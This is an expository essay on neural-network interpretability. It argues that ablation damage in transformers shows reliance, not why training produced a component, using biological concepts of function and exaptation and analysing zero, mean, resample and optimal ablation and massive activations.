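# Why ablation damage cannot distinguish adaptive from co-opted structure in neural networks

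## Network components, training and ablation

In an ablation experiment, a researcher disables one part of a trained neural network and measures how much worse the network performs. Researchers often use this single experiment to answer both whether the trained network relies on the part now and why training produced it. These questions are easy to confuse, but the network's failure without the part doesn't show that training built the part for that job.

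Ablation and the reasoning behind it both come from neuroscience. For over two hundred years, investigators have destroyed selected brain tissue to learn its function, according to Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that if a lesion leads to a behavioural deficit, neuroscientists assume that the region helps to produce the behaviour. Work on language models often uses similar language. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls setting a component's output to zero "a clear test of necessity". In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) describes the procedure as a standard way to infer which components cause a behaviour, then shows how easily it goes wrong. Geiger and colleagues more cautiously say that ablation studies try to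 determine whether a network uses a concept, and leave open how it does so. Such an experiment aims to measure reliance, which means only that the trained network performs worse without the component, whatever the component's origin.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, a vector called its embedding. Each layer updates these vectors, and the network then outputs a probability for every possible next token.

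Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vectors between input and output as a residual stream. Each token position has one running total. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back in. Before layer $l$ the stream therefore holds

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} F_k\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

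where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $F_k$ is the computation in layer $k$. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and both words stand for multiplication by a matrix. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the total until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions, and each consists of several heads working side by side. For a given token, a head computes one score for that token and one for each earlier token. The softmax function then exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $A_{ij}$ as the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the head adds to the stream at token $i$ the vector

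$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1.$$

The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head reads from each token, and $W_O$ determines where in the residual stream the result is written. The attention weights sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token holds anything useful. Elhage and colleagues also show that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the others in the same layer.

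The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

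Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Because the divisor depends on every entry, ablating a component can also change the scaled values of entries it did not write. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4, 0, 0). Its root mean square is 2.5, so the next layer receives the first entry as 1.2 (leaving the learned factors aside). If a researcher removes the component that wrote the 4, the root mean square drops to 1.5 and the next layer receives the first entry as 2.0.

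Recent models keep this basic design but modify parts of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes a residual stream several times the usual width, made up of parallel copies that a learned matrix mixes between layers. The models also add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's attention weights can total less than one, or even close to zero.

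A component here is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately. It may be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or an activation, which is a value the network computes between input and output.

### How training sets the weights

The entries of all these matrices are the network's parameters, or weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.

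The gradient $g_t$ is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, at step $t$. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while all the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random sample of the training data, a minibatch, so the gradient is a noisy estimate. It is also local, in that the slope for a weight in one head depends on what every other component computes at that point in training.

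Few language models use this plain rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The suggested settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Parameters with steady gradients of 0.001 and 1 both move by roughly $\alpha$ per step, while a parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. The size of an Adam step is therefore a poor guide to how much the step was likely to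 reduce the loss.

Most training runs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, whatever the weight does for the network. Many programmers had implemented it by adding to the loss a penalty on large weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so weights with large gradients shrink too little. Their fix, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default in many frameworks, with a decay setting that is often 0.01. Frameworks usually multiply that setting by the learning rate. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, a weight that receives no gradient therefore loses one part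 in 100,000 per step, and after 100,000 steps it has fallen to about 37% of its starting value.

Muon, now a serious rival to AdamW, treats each weight matrix as a whole and adjusts the matrix's update so that the update acts with about equal strength in every direction it affects. *DeepSeek-V4* used Muon for most of the network and kept AdamW for the embedding, the final prediction layer and the normalisation factors, with weight decay on the Muon weights too. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also splits the query weights (one of the two sets of weights behind the attention scores) by head, so that each head gets its own rescaling. The choice of optimiser has lasting effects on the network. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), small language models first trained with Muon did better than those first trained with AdamW after further training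 on mathematics questions when the original training was short (2.4 billion tokens), but worse when it was longer.

Chance also shapes trained networks. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and in language model training it fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied more. By the end of training, models that differed only in their seed agreed at about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lillian and colleagues saw something similar inside a much smaller network that steered a robot's metal loop along a wire. They trained it from scratch five times and ablated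 ten groups of neurons in each trained network. The final structures differed greatly, but when the researchers sorted the groups by the effect of removing them, they found six kinds, each present in at least four of the five networks.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one step of training. Van der Wal and colleagues have 154 checkpoints for every run, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and onward, doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Developers of open-weight models generally publish only the final weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an exception, a family of language models whose developers released intermediate checkpoints and data for every stage of training.

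### Measuring ablation damage

Ablation damage is the loss of the ablated network minus the loss of the intact one, on a stated set of inputs. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $c$ for the component, $r$ for the replacement value and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$. Then

$$\Delta(c;\, \theta, \mathcal{D}, r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta^{\,c \leftarrow r}(x),\, y\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)\Big],$$

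where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $c \leftarrow r$ means that $r$ overrides whatever the component would have computed. Later layers run as usual on the altered stream, and nobody retrains anything. The replacement value can be zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result. A positive $\Delta$ means that the network got worse. Studies that score accuracy subtract the other way round, intact minus ablated, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does in its study of heads that emerge during later stages of training.

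*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment that zeroed heads in the 16-head first layer of a transformer language model, then measured loss on ordinary validation text and accuracy on a separate probe task. The damage column below is each loss minus 1.706.

| Heads set to zero | Loss on text | Damage (nats) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.706 | – | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 1.712 | 0.006 | 0.831 |
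| Head 6 | 1.740 | 0.034 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 1.715 | 0.009 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 1.725 | 0.019 | 0.596 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 1.823 | 0.117 | 0.151 |
| Four comparison heads | 1.802 | 0.096 | 0.847 |
| All 16 | 3.963 | 2.257 | 0.129 |

For head 6 the damage is 1.740 − 1.706 = 0.034 nats, which means the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token falls from 18.2% to 17.6%. The four single-head figures add up to 0.068, well short of the 0.117 that results from removing the four together, so the damage from removing several heads can't be found by adding up their individual figures. Damage depends just as much on the inputs. On ordinary text the four chosen heads look little different from the four comparison heads, but on the probe task, removing the chosen four ruins performance, while removing the comparison four has no visible effect. The single head whose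 removal does the most damage also changes, from head 6 on text to head 15 on the probe.

An ablation measurement can be spoiled by where the ablation is applied or which metric is used. Huang audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of an attention layer's output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with 144 heads, the scores from this code had almost no correlation with those from a correct removal (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small gets 0% of simple additions right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy there. It scores 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head can reduce the model's confidence without changing any answer. The log-probability of the correct answer, which is the negative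 of the loss, still changes in both cases.

Huang picked the five most damaging heads on one half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them caused average damage of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five, which is solid evidence that the network relies on them. It is less clear whether they matter for copying in particular, because removing them also hurt the additions, and their extra effect on copying was not reliably different from that of random heads.

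Calculating $\Delta$ requires the weights, the inputs with their correct answers, and the replacement value. The weights are normally those of the final checkpoint, but $\Delta$ can be calculated at any other checkpoint too. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) did this at three points in the training of a small transformer with four layers of four heads. Before a transition in the network's learning, zeroing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. Midway through the transition, zeroing a particular first-layer head raised it by 1.41 nats in one version of the task, and afterwards zeroing any one first-layer head raised it by between 3.1 and 3.7 nats.

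## What it means for a component to be selected, co-opted or left over

If ablating a head does more damage late in training than early, the network has come to rely on it more. This increase does not explain why training gave the head's weights their present form. The same two questions arise in biology, where someone who asks what the heart is for may want to know what it contributes to the body now, or why animals have hearts at all. Philosophers have developed a different account of function for each question.

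### Two accounts of function

On the causal-role account, given its standard version in *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975), a part's function is what it now contributes to something the whole system can do. The heart functions as a pump because it can pump and its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen around the body. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise doesn't help explain circulation. A part's function in this sense depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. In the earlier ablation experiment, the head whose removal did the most damage changed with the task, so a claim about a head's causal role has to name the task.

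Ablation is a natural way to look for causal roles, but it can miss some. Cummins criticised earlier philosophers for treating a part's function as something the system can't do without the part. He pointed out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although his right kidney could do this alone. Likewise, ablating a component that takes part in a computation can cause no damage if another component compensates for its loss.

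Cummins denied that functions of this kind explain why a natural part is there. He imagined a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building and lodged in a mosaic, where local people used its shadow for centuries to tell the time. The stone's function is to show the time, but that function doesn't explain why the stone is there.

On the selected-effect account, a part's function is the past effect that explains why the part exists. Larry Wright proposed an early version in 1973, on which the heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it makes a noise. Cummins replied that this "because" needed explaining as much as the word "function" did. Later philosophers explained it through natural selection. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989)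 emphasises copying. Very roughly, an item has F as its proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists because they did F.

On this account, a part can malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has pumping as its proper function, whereas Cummins's definition requires a part to be capable of whatever it functions as. Proper function also depends on history. In one of Millikan's thought experiments, molecules come together by chance to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart pumps blood but has no proper function, because it is not a copy of anything. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model, every ablation would give the same result in both networks, even though training had shaped only one of them.

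The causal-role and selected-effects accounts of function are compatible. Millikan treated Cummins's account as a theory of what it is to function *as* something, and *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths 1993) used a Cummins-style explanation to define a trait's proper functions. The claim that a network relies on a component concerns the component's causal role, while the claim that training built the component for its job concerns selected effects.

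### Adaptations, exaptations and spandrels

According to Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, biologists had long used the word "adaptation" without separating a feature's current use from its origin. Some applied it to any feature that helps an organism now, and others only to a feature that natural selection built for its present role. Gould and Vrba kept the word for the narrower sense and coined "exaptation" for a useful feature with a different origin. An exaptation may have evolved for another use, or for no use at all, before organisms co-opted it.

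One of their examples comes from Darwin. A young mammal's skull has unfused joints, called sutures, which make birth easier and may be necessary for it. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to hatch from an egg, have sutures too. Darwin inferred that sutures arose from the laws of growth and that mammals took advantage of them later.

Gould and Vrba thought that biologists had especially neglected exaptations that began with no use. The best-known analogy for such a feature comes from *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). When builders set a dome on rounded arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels remain between the arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the spandrels hold mosaics of the four evangelists. Gould later wrote in *The Pattern of Life's History* that spandrels are architectural by-products that house the evangelists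 wonderfully, although nobody built them for that purpose. Gould and Lewontin were attacking the habit of dividing an organism into traits and telling an adaptive story about each one. Researchers can easily do the same with a network's heads and neurons.

### The four categories in a trained network

To carry these ideas over to gradient descent, it helps to see exactly how a component's effects shape its weights. Take a component with weights $\theta^c$ and output $h_c$. By the chain rule, the gradient for its weights at step $t$ is

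$$g_t^{c} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial h_c}{\partial \theta^c}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_c}\right],$$

averaged over the minibatch. The second factor is the rate at which the loss would change if the component's output changed. If nothing later in the network uses the output, this factor is zero and the loss doesn't push on the weights at all.

A component's role is what it does, on which inputs, and by way of which later components. One head's role might be to supply the previous token, in repeated text, to a particular head in the next layer. The chain rule adds up contributions over inputs and over paths through the network, so the gradient splits into a part that comes through the role and a part that comes from everything else. Under plain gradient descent with weight decay $\lambda$, the weights after $T$ steps are

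$$\theta^c_T = (1-\alpha\lambda)^T\, \theta^c_0 \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\alpha\lambda)^{T-t}\big(g^{\text{role}}_t + g^{\text{rest}}_t\big).$$

The final weights are what remains of the initial weights, plus what remains of every push since. (Under Adam the split is less clean, because the rescaling of each step depends on both parts of the gradient together.)

This sum does not isolate the effect of each push, because earlier pushes change later ones. A push through the role at step 100 moves the weights, which changes every later gradient, including the part that doesn't come through the role. The definition of "selected" therefore has to be counterfactual. A structure counts as selected for its present role if it would not have formed, or would have formed much more weakly, without the role's part of the gradient.

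Each of the four categories then has a test sentence, which is true of a structure if the structure belongs there.

| Category | Test sentence | In use now? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | It took this form because its present role lowered the loss. | Yes |
| Co-opted | It took this form for another reason, and its present role came later. | Yes |
| By-product | It took this form as a side effect, and the form itself never lowered the loss. | No |
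| Vestigial | It took this form because it once lowered the loss, and it no longer does. | No |

A component can be co-opted through a change elsewhere in the network. Suppose an early head already marks the start of each sentence, and a later head learns to use the mark. Training shaped the later head's weights because reading the mark reduced the loss, but the early head's weights need not have changed at all. Ablating the early head would now do damage because the later head uses its mark, even though that use played no part in forming the early head.

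By-products should be common, because the same weights serve many inputs. An update that improves a layer's output on one kind of text also alters its output on every other kind. Gould and Vrba suspected something similar in female spotted hyenas, whose genitals closely resemble the male's and play a part in greeting. They thought high levels of male hormones made the females large and dominant, and that the male-like genitals were a side effect, only later used in greeting. But they allowed that selection could have favoured the genitals instead, with large size as the side effect.

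A vestigial structure may have lost its use because the relevant text disappeared from the training data, or because another component took over the job. It can last a long time. If weight decay shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000 per step and the weight receives no gradient, it keeps about 90% of its size after 10,000 steps. A head's output depends on the product of two such matrices, $W_O$ and $W_V$, so the output would keep about 82% of its size if the head's inputs and attention weights stayed the same. At the final checkpoint, the vestigial structure could look just like a by-product that never had a use.

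Some structures fall between two categories, and the hardest to classify are those that training first co-opts and then reshapes. Suppose a weight starts at 0.05, and in the first half of training the gradients from role A raise it by 0.70. Role A then disappears from the data, a later head starts to use the component for role B, and the gradients from role B raise the weight by another 0.20, to 0.95 if we ignore weight decay. Most of the increase came from role A, but the last 0.20 may have made the component far better at role B, so we can't tell which role better explains the structure just by comparing the two increases.

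Gould and Vrba illustrated this problem with an account in which feathers first evolved for warmth and selection later modified them for flight. They called the basic design an exaptation for flight and the later changes "secondary adaptations", and thought that biologists could in principle tell them apart. Researchers can make the same distinction in a network if they can separate a component's features. For example, a head's tendency to attend to the previous token might be co-opted, and the later sharpening of that tendency selected. If a single weight carries both, neither label fits, and it is better to state what contributed to the weight, in what order and by how much.

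### Whether gradient descent selects

An obvious objection is that gradient descent doesn't select anything. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce at different rates, whereas training changes a single network that has no rivals and doesn't reproduce. Cummins wrote that natural selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". Mutation produces new genetic plans regardless of their usefulness, and selection then removes the bad ones. Gradient descent instead alters a single plan, without choosing among alternatives.

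Cummins argued that a structure's usefulness can't explain why an organism has it, because the processes that produce the structure don't depend on what it does. In gradient descent, the update to a component's weights does depend on what the component does, through the factor $\partial \ell / \partial h_c$, which measures how the loss changes with the component's output. His argument is therefore weaker for networks than for organisms, whether or not gradient descent counts as selection.

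A defender of the word could stretch Millikan's definition. Each step's weights are a slightly altered copy of the previous step's, so training produces a kind of lineage, though one with a single member at a time. Another option is to drop the requirement of reproduction, as the philosopher Garson does in his generalised selected-effects theory. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention in a population. Neurons don't have offspring, but one may outlast another because of what it does, and Garson thinks that is enough to give it a function. He also includes trial-and-error learning, as when an infant learns that a piercing cry is more likely to get its father's attention.

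Critics objected that soft rocks on a beach erode while hard ones remain, yet nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson replied that the members of a population must affect one another's prospects, whereas rocks on a beach erode independently. The critics then gave examples of rocks that do affect one another, in a rockfall or a rock tumbler. Garson has since accepted that one of these critics, Schulte, raises a problem that calls for a substantive revision of the theory, so the definition above is not final.

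Components in a network affect one another's training. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax over one score per token, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At a probability of 0.5, the slope is −0.5. If one head has already raised the probability to 0.9, the slope is only −0.1, and the push on another head to raise the score further is about a fifth as strong. Weight decay also shrinks weights that the loss gradient doesn't maintain. When some structures fade and others last because of what they do, the process looks a lot like differential retention. But differential retention is a worse description of how structures form, because gradient steps also build new structure.

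It is simpler not to say that components have purposes. Whether training built a component for its present role depends on whether the role's effect on the loss brought the weights to their present form. Answering that takes a causal history running through the loss, and the chain rule provides one without requiring a population. Similarly, hard rocks remain on a beach because they are hard, and we can say so without claiming that their hardness has a purpose. A causal history doesn't by itself establish what a component is supposed to do, so it gives no standard for calling the component defective. But we don't need such a standard to find out why a component exists, and calling a component "selected" need only mean that it has this kind of causal history.

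### What the comparison with evolution loses

Differences between evolution and gradient descent affect how far the biological categories can guide research on networks. Mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, while each gradient step is based on an estimate of what would lower the loss. Gould and Vrba wrote that all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their later effects. This may be true of a structure in a network before its new use begins, but it is not true of the new use itself, because the gradient moves later components towards reading useful structure that already exists. Co-option may therefore depend less on luck in a network than in an organism.

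A gradient also depends on what a small change *would* do, whereas selection can only favour a trait that already makes a difference. Suppose every entry of a head's output matrix $W_O$ is zero. The head adds nothing to the residual stream, so its ablation damage is zero. The gradient for $W_O$ is generally not zero, however, because a slight change in the matrix would lower the loss, and so the head starts to contribute as training continues. Late in training, the gradient may have shrunk to zero even though removing the head would greatly increase the loss. The two measures can differ in these ways because ablation damage is the effect of removing a component's whole contribution, while the gradient reflects the effect of changing it slightly.

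Finally, gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once. In a sexually reproducing population, a gene appears in many individuals with different combinations of other genes, so selection can act on its average effect. At each training step, a component is adjusted in only one context, the rest of the network as it stands at that step. Gould and Lewontin's warning against explaining each trait separately therefore applies at least as strongly to networks. For example, a head may have taken its form because another head had a weakness that later disappeared.

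### What the loss explains and what it leaves open

A trained network depends on more than its loss function. The architecture determines which components exist, including how many heads each layer has. The initial weights and the order of the data affect which head ends up with which function, and the optimiser turns gradients into weight updates. To say that the objective selected a structure is to say that, given these other conditions, the network has the structure because of the structure's effect on the loss.

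Cummins pointed out that even if a part's function did explain its presence, it wouldn't explain why that part is there instead of another that does the same job. In a language model, the loss may explain why some head copies earlier words, while the random seed explains why it is head 5 and not head 9. The robot networks of Lillian and colleagues seem to fit this pattern, since mostly the same kinds of neuron group recurred in different structures. But the networks had more in common than their loss, so the recurrence doesn't prove that the loss was responsible.

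Often both the loss and something else, such as the architecture, shape a component. A standard attention head, for example, must put all of its attention somewhere, even when none of it is useful. If the head learns to put the surplus somewhere harmless, the loss may have favoured that habit over more harmful ones, but under a different architecture there would have been no surplus to place. Whether the objective selected the habit or the architecture produced it depends on which of the two we vary while holding the other fixed.

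Weight decay makes it harder to decide what counts as part of the objective. Loshchilov and Hutter's proof implies that, under plain gradient descent, including the decay in the loss and applying it in a separate step can produce exactly the same network. It would be odd to attribute a structure in that network to the objective in one case and to the optimiser in the other. The simplest remedy is to count only the prediction loss as the objective and to treat weight decay as part of the optimiser, however it is implemented.

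## How the replacement value changes the measured damage

Later layers still read from the place where an ablated component writes, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace its output. For some components, this choice determines whether the ablation does enormous damage or none at all. It is therefore worth checking that a network's apparent reliance on a component doesn't come from the replacement value before asking why the network relies on it.

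### The common replacement values

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the component's activation on input $x$ is a single number $a(x)$. Over the inputs in $\mathcal{D}$ it has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so we can write it as its mean plus a deviation:

$$a(x) = \mu + d(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[d(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[d(x)^2] = \sigma^2.$$

The mean is the same for every input, so only the deviation carries information about a particular input. The usual replacement values affect the two parts differently.

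| Ablation | Replacement value $r$ | Change $r - a(x)$ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $-\mu - d(x)$ | $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $-d(x)$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Resample | $a(x') = \mu + d(x')$ | $d(x') - d(x)$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Noise | $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ | $\sigma\varepsilon - d(x)$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | $(a^* - \mu) - d(x)$ | $(a^* - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$ |

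Here $x'$ is another input drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$, $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and $a^*$ is the constant that gives the ablated network its lowest loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta^{\,c \leftarrow a}(x),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Zero ablation removes both an activation's mean and its deviation from that mean, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling replaces the deviation with one from an unrelated input, so it typically moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as mean ablation does.

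"Noise ablation" can mean either adding noise to an activation or replacing the activation with noise. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first a partial ablation because the result still depends on the input. The table refers to the second. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also uses the second for attention heads, drawing the noise once per head and keeping it fixed so that differences between draws can't distort a comparison between two states of the network.

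When $\mu$ is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same operation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on units that respond to particular grammatical phenomena. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five families of language model whose average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. The choice also made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of questions.

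The size of the change to a head's output is a poor guide to the damage. In one experiment from *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroing between five and ten heads of the model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, raised its score on a mathematics contest from 30.0% to 36.6%. Halving the output of those heads moves each activation only half as far, yet it lowered the score to 20.0%. That contest has 30 questions, so the two results differ by only five answers. Halving also did worse than zeroing on a second contest, where zeroing lowered the score from 67.4% to 61.4% and halving lowered it to 56.6%.

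### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can damage a network by deleting information about the input that later layers use, or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose an activation is +1 on French text and −1 on English text, and the inputs are half French and half English. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, which indicates neither language. Resampling sets it to −1 on half of the French inputs, and later layers then process French text as if it were English. Both replacements remove all the information about the current input's language, but resampling also inserts false information, so its measured damage combines the two effects.

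Spoofing can also occur when the replacement contradicts what other components have written to the residual stream. Later layers then receive a combination of signals that was absent from training, and their outputs may become incoherent.

Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. Li and Janson wanted to know how well the network could do without any information from the component, and reasoned that the best-performing replacement gives the closest estimate. If one uninformative replacement does less damage than another, the extra damage from the worse one can't be due to missing information.

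Li and Janson also proved that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant $a$ replaces the activation. If the replacement is random, as in resampling, the average loss is the average of $g$ over the random values, which can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. They measure loss against the intact network's own predictions, but the same argument works for loss against the correct answers. In practice, they look for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean and keeping the network's weights frozen.

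Li and Janson tested optimal ablation in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Tom". For the median component, mean ablation did about three times as much damage as optimal ablation, resampling between five and six times as much, and zero ablation nine times as much. If their analysis is right, most of the damage that the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing.

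They also compared each method with a more careful replacement, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names. This keeps almost everything about the input except the information the task needs. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to the ranking from this replacement (a rank correlation of 0.907), followed by mean ablation (0.825) and zero ablation (0.590). The careful replacement only works for tasks where someone can construct such matched inputs, whereas optimal ablation needs only a set of inputs and a loss.

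Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain under optimal ablation, since every possible value of an activation might convey something to later layers. The optimal constant also depends on the inputs used to find it. If all the inputs in the earlier example are French, the activation is always +1, and both mean and optimal ablation leave it there, so the measured damage is zero even if the network would fail on these inputs without the mark. Both methods measure how much the network needs information that varies across the chosen inputs, so they can miss a constant that the network needs.

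### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of such a constant. It reports that a handful of activations in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. It calls an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, one short input produced about 40,000 activations in a layer, and at most four were massive. The massive activations always appeared in the same two entries of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

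Sun and colleagues replaced these activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, as well as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 5.47 corresponds to a loss of 1.70 nats. The perplexities below are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

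| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

A researcher who tried only zero ablation would conclude that LLaMA2-7B can't work without these four activations, but would conclude that they don't matter after trying only mean ablation. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect, so the collapse depends on which activations are zeroed.

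Separating the mean from the variation around it resolves the conflict. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.0. Zero ablation therefore moves it about 18 times as far as mean ablation does. The network depends on the large constant but works without the small variation. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, which the network adds regardless of input. This finding does not explain how training produces them.

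Normalisation is one reason why removing a constant could do so much harm. Each token's vector in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 entries, and a single entry of 2,557 gives the vector a root mean square of about 40. Normalisation therefore divides the other entries by at least 40 before the next layer receives them. If those entries have a root mean square of 1, zero ablation means the next layer receives them undivided, around 40 times larger than usual.

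Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 18 models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. In the other 17, the effects of zeroing them varied widely, as these WikiText results show.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their means | Damage from zeroing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 | 54.42 |
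| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 | 15.47 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.84 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 7.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 | 2.54 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | 2.31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 0.02 |
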